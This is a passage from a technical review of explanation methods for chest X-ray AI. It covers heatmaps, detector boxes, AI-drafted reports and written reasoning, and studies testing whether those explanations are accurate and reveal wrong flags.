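Separate maps can still look alike. If one finding has weights of 2 and −1 and another has weights of 4 and −2, their heatmaps are identical after scaling. Training can bring the weights closer to proportional when two findings usually occur together. Heatmaps for findings that overlap on the image, such as an effusion and the collapsed lung beside it, will also colour much the same area even if the network distinguishes the findings well.

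Several research models show signs of this mixing. In *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), heatmaps for lung lesions and pneumonia spread into areas occupied by other findings. *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022) found that a chest CT classifier identified atelectasis better when an effusion was also present. A second classifier, trained only on nodules, appeared to have learned larger diseases that often occur alongside them. Its heatmap could highlight one of those diseases and still correctly show how the classifier works.

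Some developers link the findings on purpose. The model in *C2A* (2026) passes information between five findings, starting from how often they occur together in the training data. The evidence for one finding can then come partly from the region of another, so a radiologist who sees colour in that other region cannot easily tell whether the heatmap is wrong.

Small abnormalities are hard to locate on heatmaps because the grids are coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues' maps had 14 rows and 14 columns, and those in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) had seven of each. On a radiograph 35 cm wide, each of seven columns covers 5 cm, so a nodule 1 cm across fills about 3% of a cell. Enlarging the map smooths its edges but adds no detail, so the radiologist sees a blurred red area over ribs, vessels and perhaps a nodule.

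Scaling each map to its own maximum hides how strong the evidence is. The weighted sums for consolidation were 8 and 2 in the lower half of the image, which became 1 and 0.25. In a patient with much weaker evidence, sums of 0.8 and 0.2 would also become 1 and 0.25, so both patients would get the same heatmap. Even a finding that the classifier scores as absent can produce red areas. In the chest CT paper's example, the sums of −3, 1, −4 and 1 add up to −5, which counts against the finding, but half of the map is at full strength after steps 5 and 6.

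A fixed colour scale for all patients would prevent this, and printing the score beside the map at least warns the reader. In the Lunit display that Hong and colleagues tested, the colour showed the confidence score. Red can therefore mean "high confidence" in one product and "the most influential part of this image" in another, and readers need to know which meaning applies.

### Boxes and outlines

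A detector is trained on images in which radiologists have drawn a box or outline around each abnormality, and it learns to reproduce those marks. Its output is an estimate of where the abnormality is, so a box on normal lung is an error. A heatmap on normal lung may also be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier relied on the wrong area.

The second possibility is useful to anyone checking the tool. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM with heatmaps from a newer type of network, the vision transformer. This network divides the image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. The heatmap combines those calculations from several layers. On some radiographs, both methods coloured a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. Doctors insert these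 tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the network had learned to recognise the treatment and could miss an untreated pneumothorax, which is more urgent.

The chest CT network had a similar fault. Its heatmaps for atherosclerosis (hardened, narrowed arteries) highlighted fat in the body wall. An overweight patient scored 170% above the average, while a thinner patient with obvious calcium in the aorta scored only 108% above it. A separate detector that drew a box around the aorta would have hidden the classifier's fault.

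Drawing boxes and outlines for many findings takes a lot of work. The same paper estimates that marking 80 findings on every slice of its 36,316 scans would take more than a billion annotations, or about 30 years of work at one second each. The researchers instead used software to outline the lungs and the central chest, and penalised the network for using evidence from outside the organ where a finding belongs. This raised the thinner patient's atherosclerosis score to 157% above the average. But the median area under the ROC curve across all 80 findings fell from 0.71 to 0.68, possibly because the network lost some useful shortcuts or because the organ outlines were wrong in diseased lungs.

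A product can also draw a box around the hottest part of a heatmap, and this box looks just like a detector's on screen. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area, so a second nodule would get no box. On chest radiographs, Qiu found that boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had a median area 2.8 times that of the radiologist's box. Even when perfectly placed, a box of that size can overlap the radiologist's by at most 36%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

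Boxes from trained models can be too large as well. *RadSight* (2026) includes a radiograph on which the true box around a pneumothorax covers 2% of the image. RadSight's box covers 2.5%, while a competing model's covers 32%, so a reader using the larger box would have to search about a third of the image to check the finding. The developers chose this example, and it does not show how often either model makes such errors.

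### Heatmap, outline or both

Hong and colleagues' 2023 experiment compared different displays of the same software's results. Five trainee radiologists read 249 chest radiographs from an emergency department three times, at least a month apart. They saw the AI's results for each radiograph once as a heatmap, once as an outline with the score printed beside it, and once as both together, in random order. A thoracic radiologist had used CT to decide which significant abnormalities were visible.

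| | Abnormalities found | Sensitivity per radiograph | Accuracy per radiograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees with outline and score | 63.9% | 68.2% | 75.2% |
| Trainees with heatmap | 66.8% | 70.3% | 76.5% |
| Trainees with both | 67.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| AI alone | 81.4% | 84.6% | 77.8% |

The trainees found more abnormalities with the heatmap than with the outline (p = 0.043), and more with both than with the outline alone (p = 0.004). Adding the outline to the heatmap made no clear difference. The trainees' specificity was about 89% with every display, compared with 70.1% for the AI alone. They therefore rejected many of the AI's false marks, but they also rejected correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no better than the AI's.

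The choice of display changed the detection rate by less than four percentage points. Even with the best display, the gap between the trainees and the software was about 14 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that colour attracts attention to a mark, while an outline may stop readers from ignoring low-confidence marks. Three of the five trainees preferred the combined display, which also had the highest visual fatigue rating.

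The experiment had no session without AI, so it cannot show how much any of the displays helped. The outline also came with a printed number and the heatmap did not, so the effect of the outline cannot be separated from the effect of the number. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with merged and separate maps, a comparison that matters more for a tool that checks for many findings.

### Scores and similar cases

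A score is the easiest explanation to display. It ranks the flags on an image but gives no location or reason, and its meaning depends on calibration. Some systems also show agreement between networks. The 2022 display with separate heatmaps combined several networks and showed how many agreed on each label. In one example, only three networks supported atelectasis, with a probability of 0.583, and the researchers advised doctors to be careful with that label. But networks that learned from the same images can share the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

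The software can also show similar past cases. It reduces each image to a list of numbers, finds the stored images with the closest lists and displays them with their diagnoses. A radiologist can then compare the new shadow with old ones whose cause is known. This works poorly for an image with several findings, because the closest match may share the patient's large effusion but lack the small nodule in question.

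The comparison is more useful if the software makes it separately for each finding and each part of the image. Qiu describes a method, CIPL, that does this by comparing regions of the new image with typical examples of each finding from the training images. But the labels on those images may be wrong, so a library of past cases needs diagnoses that someone has confirmed. Software extracted the labels for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 radiographs, from written reports. A radiologist who reviewed about 700 images from this and another collection found that the labels' positive predictive values were mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than documented.

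### Reports written by AI

A vision-language model converts the image into numbers, then generates text one word (or part of a word) at a time, based on the image and the words so far. The text can be a list of findings, a draft report or an account of how the model supposedly reached its conclusion. Because earlier words influence later ones, a sentence can reflect the usual wording of reports more than the patient's image.

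*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI-written chest X-ray reports are wrong. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained their model, MAIRA-X, on 3.1 million chest radiograph examinations. Nine radiologists then reviewed reports on 600 other patients, with three checking each report, without knowing whether a radiologist or the model had written it.

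| Reports with at least one | Written by radiologists | Written by MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Error of any kind | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| Missing sentence | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Critical error confirmed by senior radiologists | 1.2% | 3.1% |

The largest difference is in missing sentences, which an explanation attached to the text cannot help with because there is no sentence to explain. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, and only one of the three noticed more than 80% of the errors. When the three most senior radiologists re-examined the critical errors and voted, both rates fell, but the radiologists' rate fell further, leaving the model's at more than twice theirs.

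These results are much better than those of an earlier model, Flamingo-CXR, which made at least one critical error in 18% of its reports on a different set of images. But the newer model was tested on images from the health system that supplied its training data, so another hospital may not get the same rates. Its predecessor, MAIRA-2, was trained on several public collections and still did poorly on Mayo Clinic images.

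### Linking sentences to regions

A draft report is easier to check if each sentence comes with a location. The model in *CURE* (2026) adds coordinates to the text. In one example, a sentence about minor atelectasis at the base of the right lung ends with the numbers 0.29, 0.66, 0.18 and 0.20. The first two place the centre of a box 29% of the way across the image and 66% of the way down, and the last two give its width and height. Software can draw the box when the radiologist selects the sentence.

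A sentence often needs no box, or several. Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025), in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, examined two collections in which experts had matched text to image regions. In one, 41% of the sentences needed no box because they described something normal or absent, and 12% to 14% needed several. In the other, which contained only phrases with a location, 22% to 24% needed more than one. Many earlier systems always returned one box, even for "No pneumothorax".

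Zhang and colleagues' own model, MedGrounder, returns any number of boxes, including none, and gives each a confidence score. MAIRA-2 can also vary the number of boxes, but it doesn't score them. To train MedGrounder, the researchers started with a collection of 2.4 million boxes in which software had linked report sentences to parts of the anatomy, and they had to remove about 80% of the boxes. For example, a sentence ruling out effusion, pneumothorax and oedema had six boxes.

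MedGrounder can add boxes to a report that another model has written, whereas MAIRA-2 generates the text and boxes together. Adding boxes afterwards is convenient, but they then show where MedGrounder locates the finding, not what led the other model to report it. If the report wrongly describes an effusion, MedGrounder may leave that sentence without a box, which would be a useful warning, or it may put a box in a plausible place at the base of the lung.

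### Written reasoning

Some models also write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, recorded radiologists thinking aloud over 100 radiographs. They then had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary reports in the same style and trained their own model on the results. In their published example, the original report does not mention the windpipe or the ribs, but the rewritten version describes both as normal. A model trained on such texts can learn to report structures as normal without examining them.

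The next stage of training rewarded the model when its final list of findings matched the labels and penalized it when the text was too short. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true, so training could reinforce a wrong explanation when the final list was correct.

The researchers tested the final list on 518 radiographs from another hospital. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of actual findings that are flagged. The score was 93% for tubes and other devices, 71% for pleural effusion, 57% for pneumothorax and 20% for fractures. If false flags and misses are equally common, an F1 score of 57% means that the model misses 43% of pneumothoraces and that 43% of its pneumothorax flags are wrong.

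Two radiologists also tried the model on ten cases. With the reasoning and a draft report, they needed about 2.5 minutes for an abnormal radiograph instead of 5.5. But they had already read every case twice, once without AI and once with only a list of findings, and they could copy the draft. The reasoning may therefore explain little of the time saved. In one case, the text described a tube that was not there.

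*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIVE, a model designed to tie its reasoning to the image. ARIVE first surveys the whole radiograph, then selects regions such as the base of one lung, describes each in turn and finally writes the report. In training, it was rewarded for choosing the right regions and making correct statements along the way, as well as for a correct report.

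They also trained versions without some of these parts. Adding written reasoning alone made the reports slightly worse, lowering the average score from 0.335 to 0.314 on a scale where 1 means no significant errors. Adding the image regions raised it to 0.320, and the extra rewards raised it to 0.360. The regions had a clearer effect on consistency. In a test on 142 radiographs, they raised the F1 score for agreement between the findings in the reasoning and those in the report from 73% to 89%. Reviewers identified more faulty reports when they could see ARIVE's reasoning, but they took longer.

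### What each form offers

| Form | What it tells the reader | What it cannot tell | What it costs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How strongly the software supports one finding | Where the finding is, or why the software flagged it | Seconds per flag, after a local test of how often each score is right |
| Heatmap for one finding | Roughly which area raised the score | The exact edge of the abnormality; often, how strong the evidence is | One extra picture per flag |
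| Merged heatmap | Which areas influenced any of the scores | Which colour belongs to which finding | A search of every coloured area for every flag |
| Box or outline from a detector | Where the software places the abnormality | What a separate classifier based its score on | A look inside each box, longer if the box is large |
| Similar past cases | What comparable images turned out to show | Whether the match is for the finding in question | Several more images, with diagnoses that someone has confirmed |
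| Draft report | Findings in context, with size, side and change over time | What the draft has left out | A full reading of the image and of every sentence |
| Report linked to regions | Where to look for each finding in the text | What the draft has left out; with boxes added later, why the model wrote the sentence | One look per box, plus a search of the rest of the image |
| Written reasoning | Which observations and alternatives the model lists | Whether those observations produced the answer | Up to a page or two of text for each image |

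## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and exposes the AI's errors

A heatmap can mark the wrong place for the finding, misrepresent what the classifier relied on, or avoid both errors and still not help a reader spot a false flag. In the invented case of the 72-year-old man, the nodule flag was correct, but its heatmap coloured the collarbone, which had no effect on the score. The chest-tube heatmaps that Wollek and colleagues found missed the pneumothorax but correctly showed what the network relied on. Suppose that the man's effusion heatmap colours the rounded angle beside his diaphragm, and that covering this angle makes the effusion score collapse. The heatmap then correctly shows what the classifier relied on and marks exactly where fluid would collect, so it doesn't help the reader see that there is no fluid.

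Localisation, faithfulness and error detection need separate tests. Localisation is how well the map's coloured area matches the abnormality. Faithfulness is how well that area matches the parts of the image that produced the AI's score. Error detection is how well the maps separate wrong flags from correct ones. A radiologist deciding whether to accept a flag needs error detection, but researchers have mostly measured localisation.

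### Does the map fall on the abnormality?

Researchers compare the map with an outline drawn by a radiologist. The hit rate is the share of maps whose hottest point lies inside the outline. The overlap score, calculated as for boxes, also falls when a map spreads too far.

Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) benchmarked seven heatmap methods on ten findings in chest radiographs. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference, and three others outlined them separately to provide a human comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than that of the three radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower.

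The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Maps did worse on small, long or irregular abnormalities. When a finding appeared in several places, such as an effusion on each side, the map often coloured one large area instead of two. But for consolidation and atelectasis, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists' outlines did, probably because the edges of these shadows are hard to agree on.

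Accurate classification did not guarantee accurate heatmaps. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, but the hottest point on its heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Radiologists located the device correctly in more than 90%.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a localisation score can be poor either because the network relies on the wrong part of the image, which the map correctly shows, or because the network uses the right part and the map misrepresents it. A hospital that rejected the tool for poor localisation could therefore be rejecting a sound classifier.

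A high score can also be misleading. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so a map that coloured the middle of every chest would often hit an enlarged heart without using any information from the image. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested for this by averaging all the radiologists' boxes for pneumonia in their training and validation images and using the result as a fixed map for every new patient. Scored pixel by pixel on a scale where 1 is perfect, the fixed map reached 0.465. Only one of eight heatmap methods beat it, the region-based XRAI, at 0.519. A detector trained on boxes reached 0.596.

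For pneumothorax, the heatmap methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, the fixed map scored 0.142, and a network trained on outlines scored 0.404. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend using a trained detector or outlining network to show where an abnormality is.

Another way to allow for chance is to compare the colour on the lesion with the colour elsewhere. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, used such a measure on 1,345 mammogram views with a cancer. Apart from a small correction for maps that leave the lesion blank, it is

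λ = log₂ [ (share of colour on the lesion ÷ lesion area) / (share of colour elsewhere ÷ remaining breast area) ].

If a lesion fills 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the colour, it has about 5.4 times as much colour per unit of area as the rest of the breast, so λ is about 2.4. If the colour is uniform, λ is 0, whatever the size of the lesion.

Grad-CAM's hottest point fell within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of fatty breasts but only 44% of views of dense ones, in which white glandular tissue can hide a tumour. Much of this difference arose because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks. Solid masses had about 3.5 times as much colour relative to their surroundings as these clusters did. After Jaheen allowed for lesion type and other differences between the groups, dense breasts still had about eight fewer hits per 100 cancers, but this difference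 was not significant once he corrected for the number of tests. Because the overall hit rate depends on which findings are in the sample, a department should calculate a separate rate for each type of finding.

In a 2026 study that also tested error detection, Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmap accuracy varied widely between findings. The hottest point of one network's heatmap fell on an enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the hospital that supplied the network's training data, but on pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) in 5% of cases at two hospitals in Hanoi.

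All these tests use findings that are present. When the AI flags a finding that is absent, there is no lesion for the map to hit, so even a hit rate of 100% would not show what the map looks like for a false flag.

### Does the map show what the network used?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and computing the heatmap again. This erases what the network learned, so the heatmap should change. If it does not, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

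Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which draws fine detail by discarding negative gradients, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed as the researchers destroyed the network layer by layer. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs no training. On a radiograph, such a map would trace ribs, vessels and the border of the heart, which could make it look convincing.

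The results of this test on one kind of image do not apply to another. On chest radiographs, Arun and colleagues found that guided backpropagation passed and that XRAI, the best method for localisation, failed. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, they counted a map as changed once it was no more similar to the original than maps from two different patients were to each other. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on specially built images in which only one of several objects determines the label. The test therefore has to be run on the network and images in question.

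Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the learned weights. To find out whether it marks the pixels the network relied on, researchers remove small patches of the image in order of importance, starting with the reddest on the map, and record the network's confidence after each removal. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly. They then repeat the test starting with the least important patches, and confidence should fall more slowly.

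Wollek and colleagues ran this test on a vision transformer's pneumothorax scores, filling the gaps with patches from an image that the network scored as negative. The figures are areas under the confidence curve, roughly the network's average confidence during the removal.

| Patches removed first | Better result | Attention-based map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | Lower | 0.04 | 0.12 |
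| Least important | Higher | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Grad-CAM was thus the less faithful method for this network, and it was also unstable. When the researchers compared maps from separately trained networks of the same design, similarity was 0.12 for Grad-CAM and 0.57 for the attention-based maps, where 1 means identical. A software update could therefore change the heatmaps radiologists see even if the tool's accuracy stays the same.

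A perturbation test can also examine the network without a heatmap. Jaheen filled in each cancer with texture from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score fell, then did the same to regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so some of the poor maps there probably showed accurately that the classifier was using other evidence. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a version for models that write reports, in which researchers black out the region that defines a finding and count how often the model still reports it.

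Such checks can show whether an error comes from the network or the heatmap. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test set restricted to images where editing the area inside the radiologist's box changes the model's answer. The model's answers on these images are known to depend on the correct location, so a heatmap that highlights a different area misrepresents what the model used, as well as where the finding is.

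Heatmaps from vision-language models have been a poor guide to which parts of an image affect the answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid each of 256 image patches in turn, recorded how much the answer changed and compared the result with the model's attention heatmap. For three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second collection of radiographs, it was slightly positive, at about 0.06.

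Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so the image had little influence for its map to show. MedGemma's best maps hit the radiologist's outline in up to 51% of cases on a different collection, compared with 37.5% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary chest X-ray classifier. A good hit rate is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

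### Does the map reveal a wrong flag?

Chapagai and colleagues tested error detection directly. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both on new radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and the two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each finding on each radiograph.

The researchers scored the plausibility of a map automatically by dividing the share of its colour inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. They called this measure enrichment. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the colour, the enrichment is 1.6. A value near 1 means that the colour is spread evenly over the image, including the arms, the neck and the black background.

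Where radiologists had marked the same findings, their hit rate was 88.8%, compared with 57.5% for the convolutional network's heatmap and 38.1% for the transformer's. The convolutional network's heatmap colour was still nearly always concentrated in the chest, with a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. The transformer's colour was spread almost evenly over the whole image, with medians between 0.98 and 1.21.

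The researchers then measured how well enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. The table lists the convolutional network first and the transformer second.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that were correct | 35.8% / 34.3% | 52.9% / 51.4% | 43.4% / 37.0% |
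| Separation by confidence | 0.646 / 0.660 | 0.607 / 0.656 | 0.685 / 0.681 |
| Separation by enrichment | 0.484 / 0.524 | 0.487 / 0.536 | 0.618 / 0.522 |
| Change from adding enrichment to the confidence measures | +0.002 / 0.000 | −0.009 / +0.005 | −0.023 / +0.002 |

In the last row, the confidence measures also include how closely the network's output for the radiograph matched its output for the mirror image. The researchers set the weights of this combined detector using NIH patients, as a manufacturer might before delivery, and applied it unchanged at the other hospitals. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site.

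Adding enrichment made the detector worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to rate them lower. It also rated them lower in Hanoi, where they were more often correct.

Much of this reversal seems to come from the mix of findings the network flagged at each hospital. Within a single finding, enrichment was barely better than chance at both hospitals. Refitting the detector with local labels corrected the direction but still did not help identify wrong flags.

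Confidence was modestly useful for identifying wrong flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Heatmaps did not protect against the failed thresholds either. With the NIH thresholds, the convolutional network's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% at the NIH to 14% at Stanford, and the transformer detected no pulmonary oedema at Stanford. Both networks still ranked images with these findings above most others, so lower thresholds could have recovered many of them. A product that shows heatmaps only for flagged findings would have displayed nothing to warn the radiologist about the missed ones.

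The hidden maps contained some information about misses. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for findings it missed than for those it correctly left unflagged, which suggests that the evidence for the missed findings fell just short of the threshold. With local labels, enrichment improved the detection of misses at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues would prefer to use such labels to reset the thresholds.

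The study used public images and research networks, and no radiologist took part. Its measure of plausibility is also crude, because an effusion map at the top of the lung would score as well as one at the base, although a radiologist would see that the first makes little sense. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a simple automatic check than against careful inspection. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain errors, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably correct. These errors cannot explain the results at Stanford and in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists supplied the labels.

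Even careful inspection of a map can miss an error when an image contains several findings. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined wrong flags from three networks on radiographs from the same Hanoi collection. When a network gave the wrong label, its map tended to highlight a real abnormality, with about 10% more of its weight there than chance would predict. If a radiologist checks such a map and the highlighted shadow is old scarring that the network flagged as consolidation, the map correctly locates an abnormality but lends support to the wrong diagnosis. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and an annotated abnormality is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

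### Why the map adds little to the score

For many networks, a short calculation explains part of this result. Suppose that the network averages each feature map before its final weighted sum, as Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network does. With A_k for feature map number k, Z for the number of positions in it, w_k for the map's weight for one finding and b for a constant, the raw score is

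z = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) × Σ A_k(i, j), with the inner sum over all positions (i, j).

The order of the sums makes no difference, so the weighting can come before the averaging. Let M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k × A_k(i, j), which is the evidence for the finding at one position. This grid of values is the class activation map. Then

z − b = (1/Z) × Σ M(i, j).

The average of the map therefore equals the score, apart from the constant. Grad-CAM gives the same picture with the negative values set to zero. The gradient of z with respect to feature map k is w_k/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM's weight for that feature map is also w_k/Z, and its heatmap is max(0, M)/Z. Scaling the colours cancels the division by Z.

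Suppose a map has four positions and a constant of −1. If the evidence at the four positions is 8, 2, −2 and 0, the average is 2. Adding the constant gives a raw score of 1, which is displayed as 0.73. Evidence of 2 at every position gives the same score. The heatmap has one bright spot in the first case and even colour in the second. It shows how the evidence is distributed, but it contains no second measurement that could contradict the score.

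A confident false flag needs strong evidence from somewhere, and in this study that evidence was usually in the chest, as it was for correct flags. The distribution of evidence therefore did not help identify wrong flags, as it could have if their evidence had usually come from outside the chest. The calculation does not apply to the vision transformer, which has no such averaging step, but its maps were no better at identifying wrong flags. LIME and SHAP, two other methods that estimate the influence of each part of the image in different ways, did not help identify wrong flags from either network.

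### Finding shortcuts across many images

Heatmaps are more useful for judging the classifier than for judging a single flag. If the heatmap highlights a chest tube on one radiograph, that might be a coincidence. If it highlights tubes on a large share of the radiographs flagged for pneumothorax, the network probably relies on them. The developers can then add cases without tubes to the training data, and a hospital can measure sensitivity separately for patients with and without tubes.

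Text and markers on the image can have the same effect. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that pneumonia classifiers had learned features of the hospital, and DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found the same in COVID-19 classifiers. Such a network can do well on new images from the hospital where it was trained but fail at other hospitals, because the marker is not associated with the disease there.

A repeated pattern in the maps is still only a reason to investigate. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined the 144 attention heads of a vision transformer, which determine which image patches influence one another. On 123 of 200 chest radiographs, one head concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text. When the researchers filled that corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half on the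 affected radiographs and stayed the same on the others.

Filling the corner with plain grey had given a misleading result because the head also attended to the grey patch. The filling itself can affect the result, which is a reason to repeat any perturbation test with a different filling.

In a version of the network trained for diagnosis, switching off the head changed the predicted label on only 5% of radiographs, and no more often on those with the corner pattern than on the rest. Switching off three suspicious heads changed the label on 10%, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the network stores the text in many places. But the text may instead have had little influence on the diagnosis. The network they first examined had learned from everyday photographs, so the head may simply respond to sharp contrast. Removing the text and counting how many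 diagnoses change would be a more direct test.

Heatmaps can also show that something has changed when a model is used at another hospital. The convolutional network's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare. The transformer's were more concentrated for some findings and less for others. Such a shift is a reason to check accuracy on local images, but Chapagai and colleagues found that it does not indicate whether the model's decisions have become less reliable.

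### An acceptance test for each finding

A department can run a small version of these tests on its own images before showing radiologists the maps. It needs about 50 correct and 50 false flags for each finding, with a radiologist's outline of every abnormality. In the earlier example, with a prevalence of 3% and a sensitivity of 90%, collecting 50 correct flags would take about 1,850 radiographs. For rare findings, the department will have to add known cases from its archive.

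1. **Localisation.** Count how often the map's hottest point falls inside the outline. Compare this with a fixed map made by averaging the outlines from other patients. With 35 hits out of 50, the hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%, so a small advantage over the fixed map means little.
2. **Faithfulness.** Fill in the hottest area with texture from its surroundings and run the software again. Then do the same with an area of equal size elsewhere in the chest. The score should fall further when the hot area is gone. If the product does not accept edited images or display its scores, ask the manufacturer for the results of this test and of the weight-randomisation test, for the version on sale.
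3. **Error detection.** Mix the correct and false flags, hide the scores, and have a radiologist who does not know the answers mark each map as plausible or implausible. If 30 of the 50 false flags have implausible maps but only five of the correct ones do, the maps contain a usable warning. If the numbers are 10 and eight, they do not. Check whether sorting the flags by score would have separated them just as well.
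4. **Shortcuts.** Look through all the maps for the finding together, including those for correct flags, and note any tube, marker or piece of text that is repeatedly red. Then compare the tool's sensitivity on images with and without it.

The department can then decide how to use the map for each type of finding. A map that fails the localisation test should not be used to show where a finding is, and a box from a trained detector may work better. A map that fails the faithfulness test should not be labelled an "explanation". If a map passes both tests but fails the error-detection test, radiologists can use it to find the place the software has marked, but they should not treat its position on a plausible structure as a reason to accept the flag.

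## What readers do when the AI flags something that is not there

A radiologist who cannot tell from the heatmap whether a flag is correct can still consider how often such flags are correct and what the image shows. A proper response weighs both. Readers can depart from this standard by accepting false flags or by rejecting correct ones. The radiology societies' joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls the tendency to rely too much on automated advice automation bias, and the tendency to reject it too readily algorithmic aversion.

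### How far a flag should change the reader's opinion

The earlier worked example assumed a prevalence of 3%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. With those figures, a flag should raise the probability of a finding from 3% to 36%, and the absence of a flag should lower it to 0.3%.

The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 3% corresponds to odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of cases with the finding that the tool flags divided by the share of cases without it that the tool flags. Here that is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the odds rise to 0.56 and the probability to 36%. Without a flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

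A flag from this tool is a good reason to look at the area again, but not reason enough on its own to report the finding.

The reader's own look at the image changes the odds in the same way. Suppose a radiologist working without AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for this finding. A suspicious appearance multiplies the odds by 16, and a normal appearance multiplies them by 0.21. The third column of the table shows the results if the reader and the tool make their errors independently, in which case the two ratios can be multiplied. The last column shows the results if half of the tool's false flags fall on images that the reader would also misjudge.

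| Reader's own look | Tool | Probability of the finding, independent errors | Probability of the finding, shared false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Flag | 90% | 47% |
| Suspicious | No flag | 5% | 9% |
| Normal | Flag | 10% | 18% |
| Normal | No flag | 0.07% | 0.07% |

When the reader and the tool both report a finding, it is very likely to be real if their errors are independent, but about as likely to be absent as present if they share half of their false positives. For example, a fold of skin that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung may lead to the same false positive from both, in which case the flag does not help the reader catch the mistake.

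In this example, a flag on a place that looked normal to the reader is still useful, because fewer of the false flags fall on such places. It would be less useful if the tool and the reader tended to miss the same findings. If the tool found only half of the findings that the reader misses, the 18% would drop to 11%.

Readers and software miss some of the same lesions. Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, tested a commercial tool for nodules, masses and consolidation with 12 doctors and 200 chest radiographs. The software detected 80% of the lesions overall, but in cases where a reader had missed a lesion, it detected only 53% (117 of 219, calculated from the published counts). Faint lesions were harder for both readers and software to detect. A department that relies on a tool's overall sensitivity will therefore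 overestimate how often the tool will catch what a radiologist misses.

A radiologist who reports a falsely flagged shadow might have reported it without the AI, so a fair test compares readings of the same image with and without AI. It also counts responses to correct flags, since a reader who ignored the tool would never be misled by it.

### What research on alarms predicts

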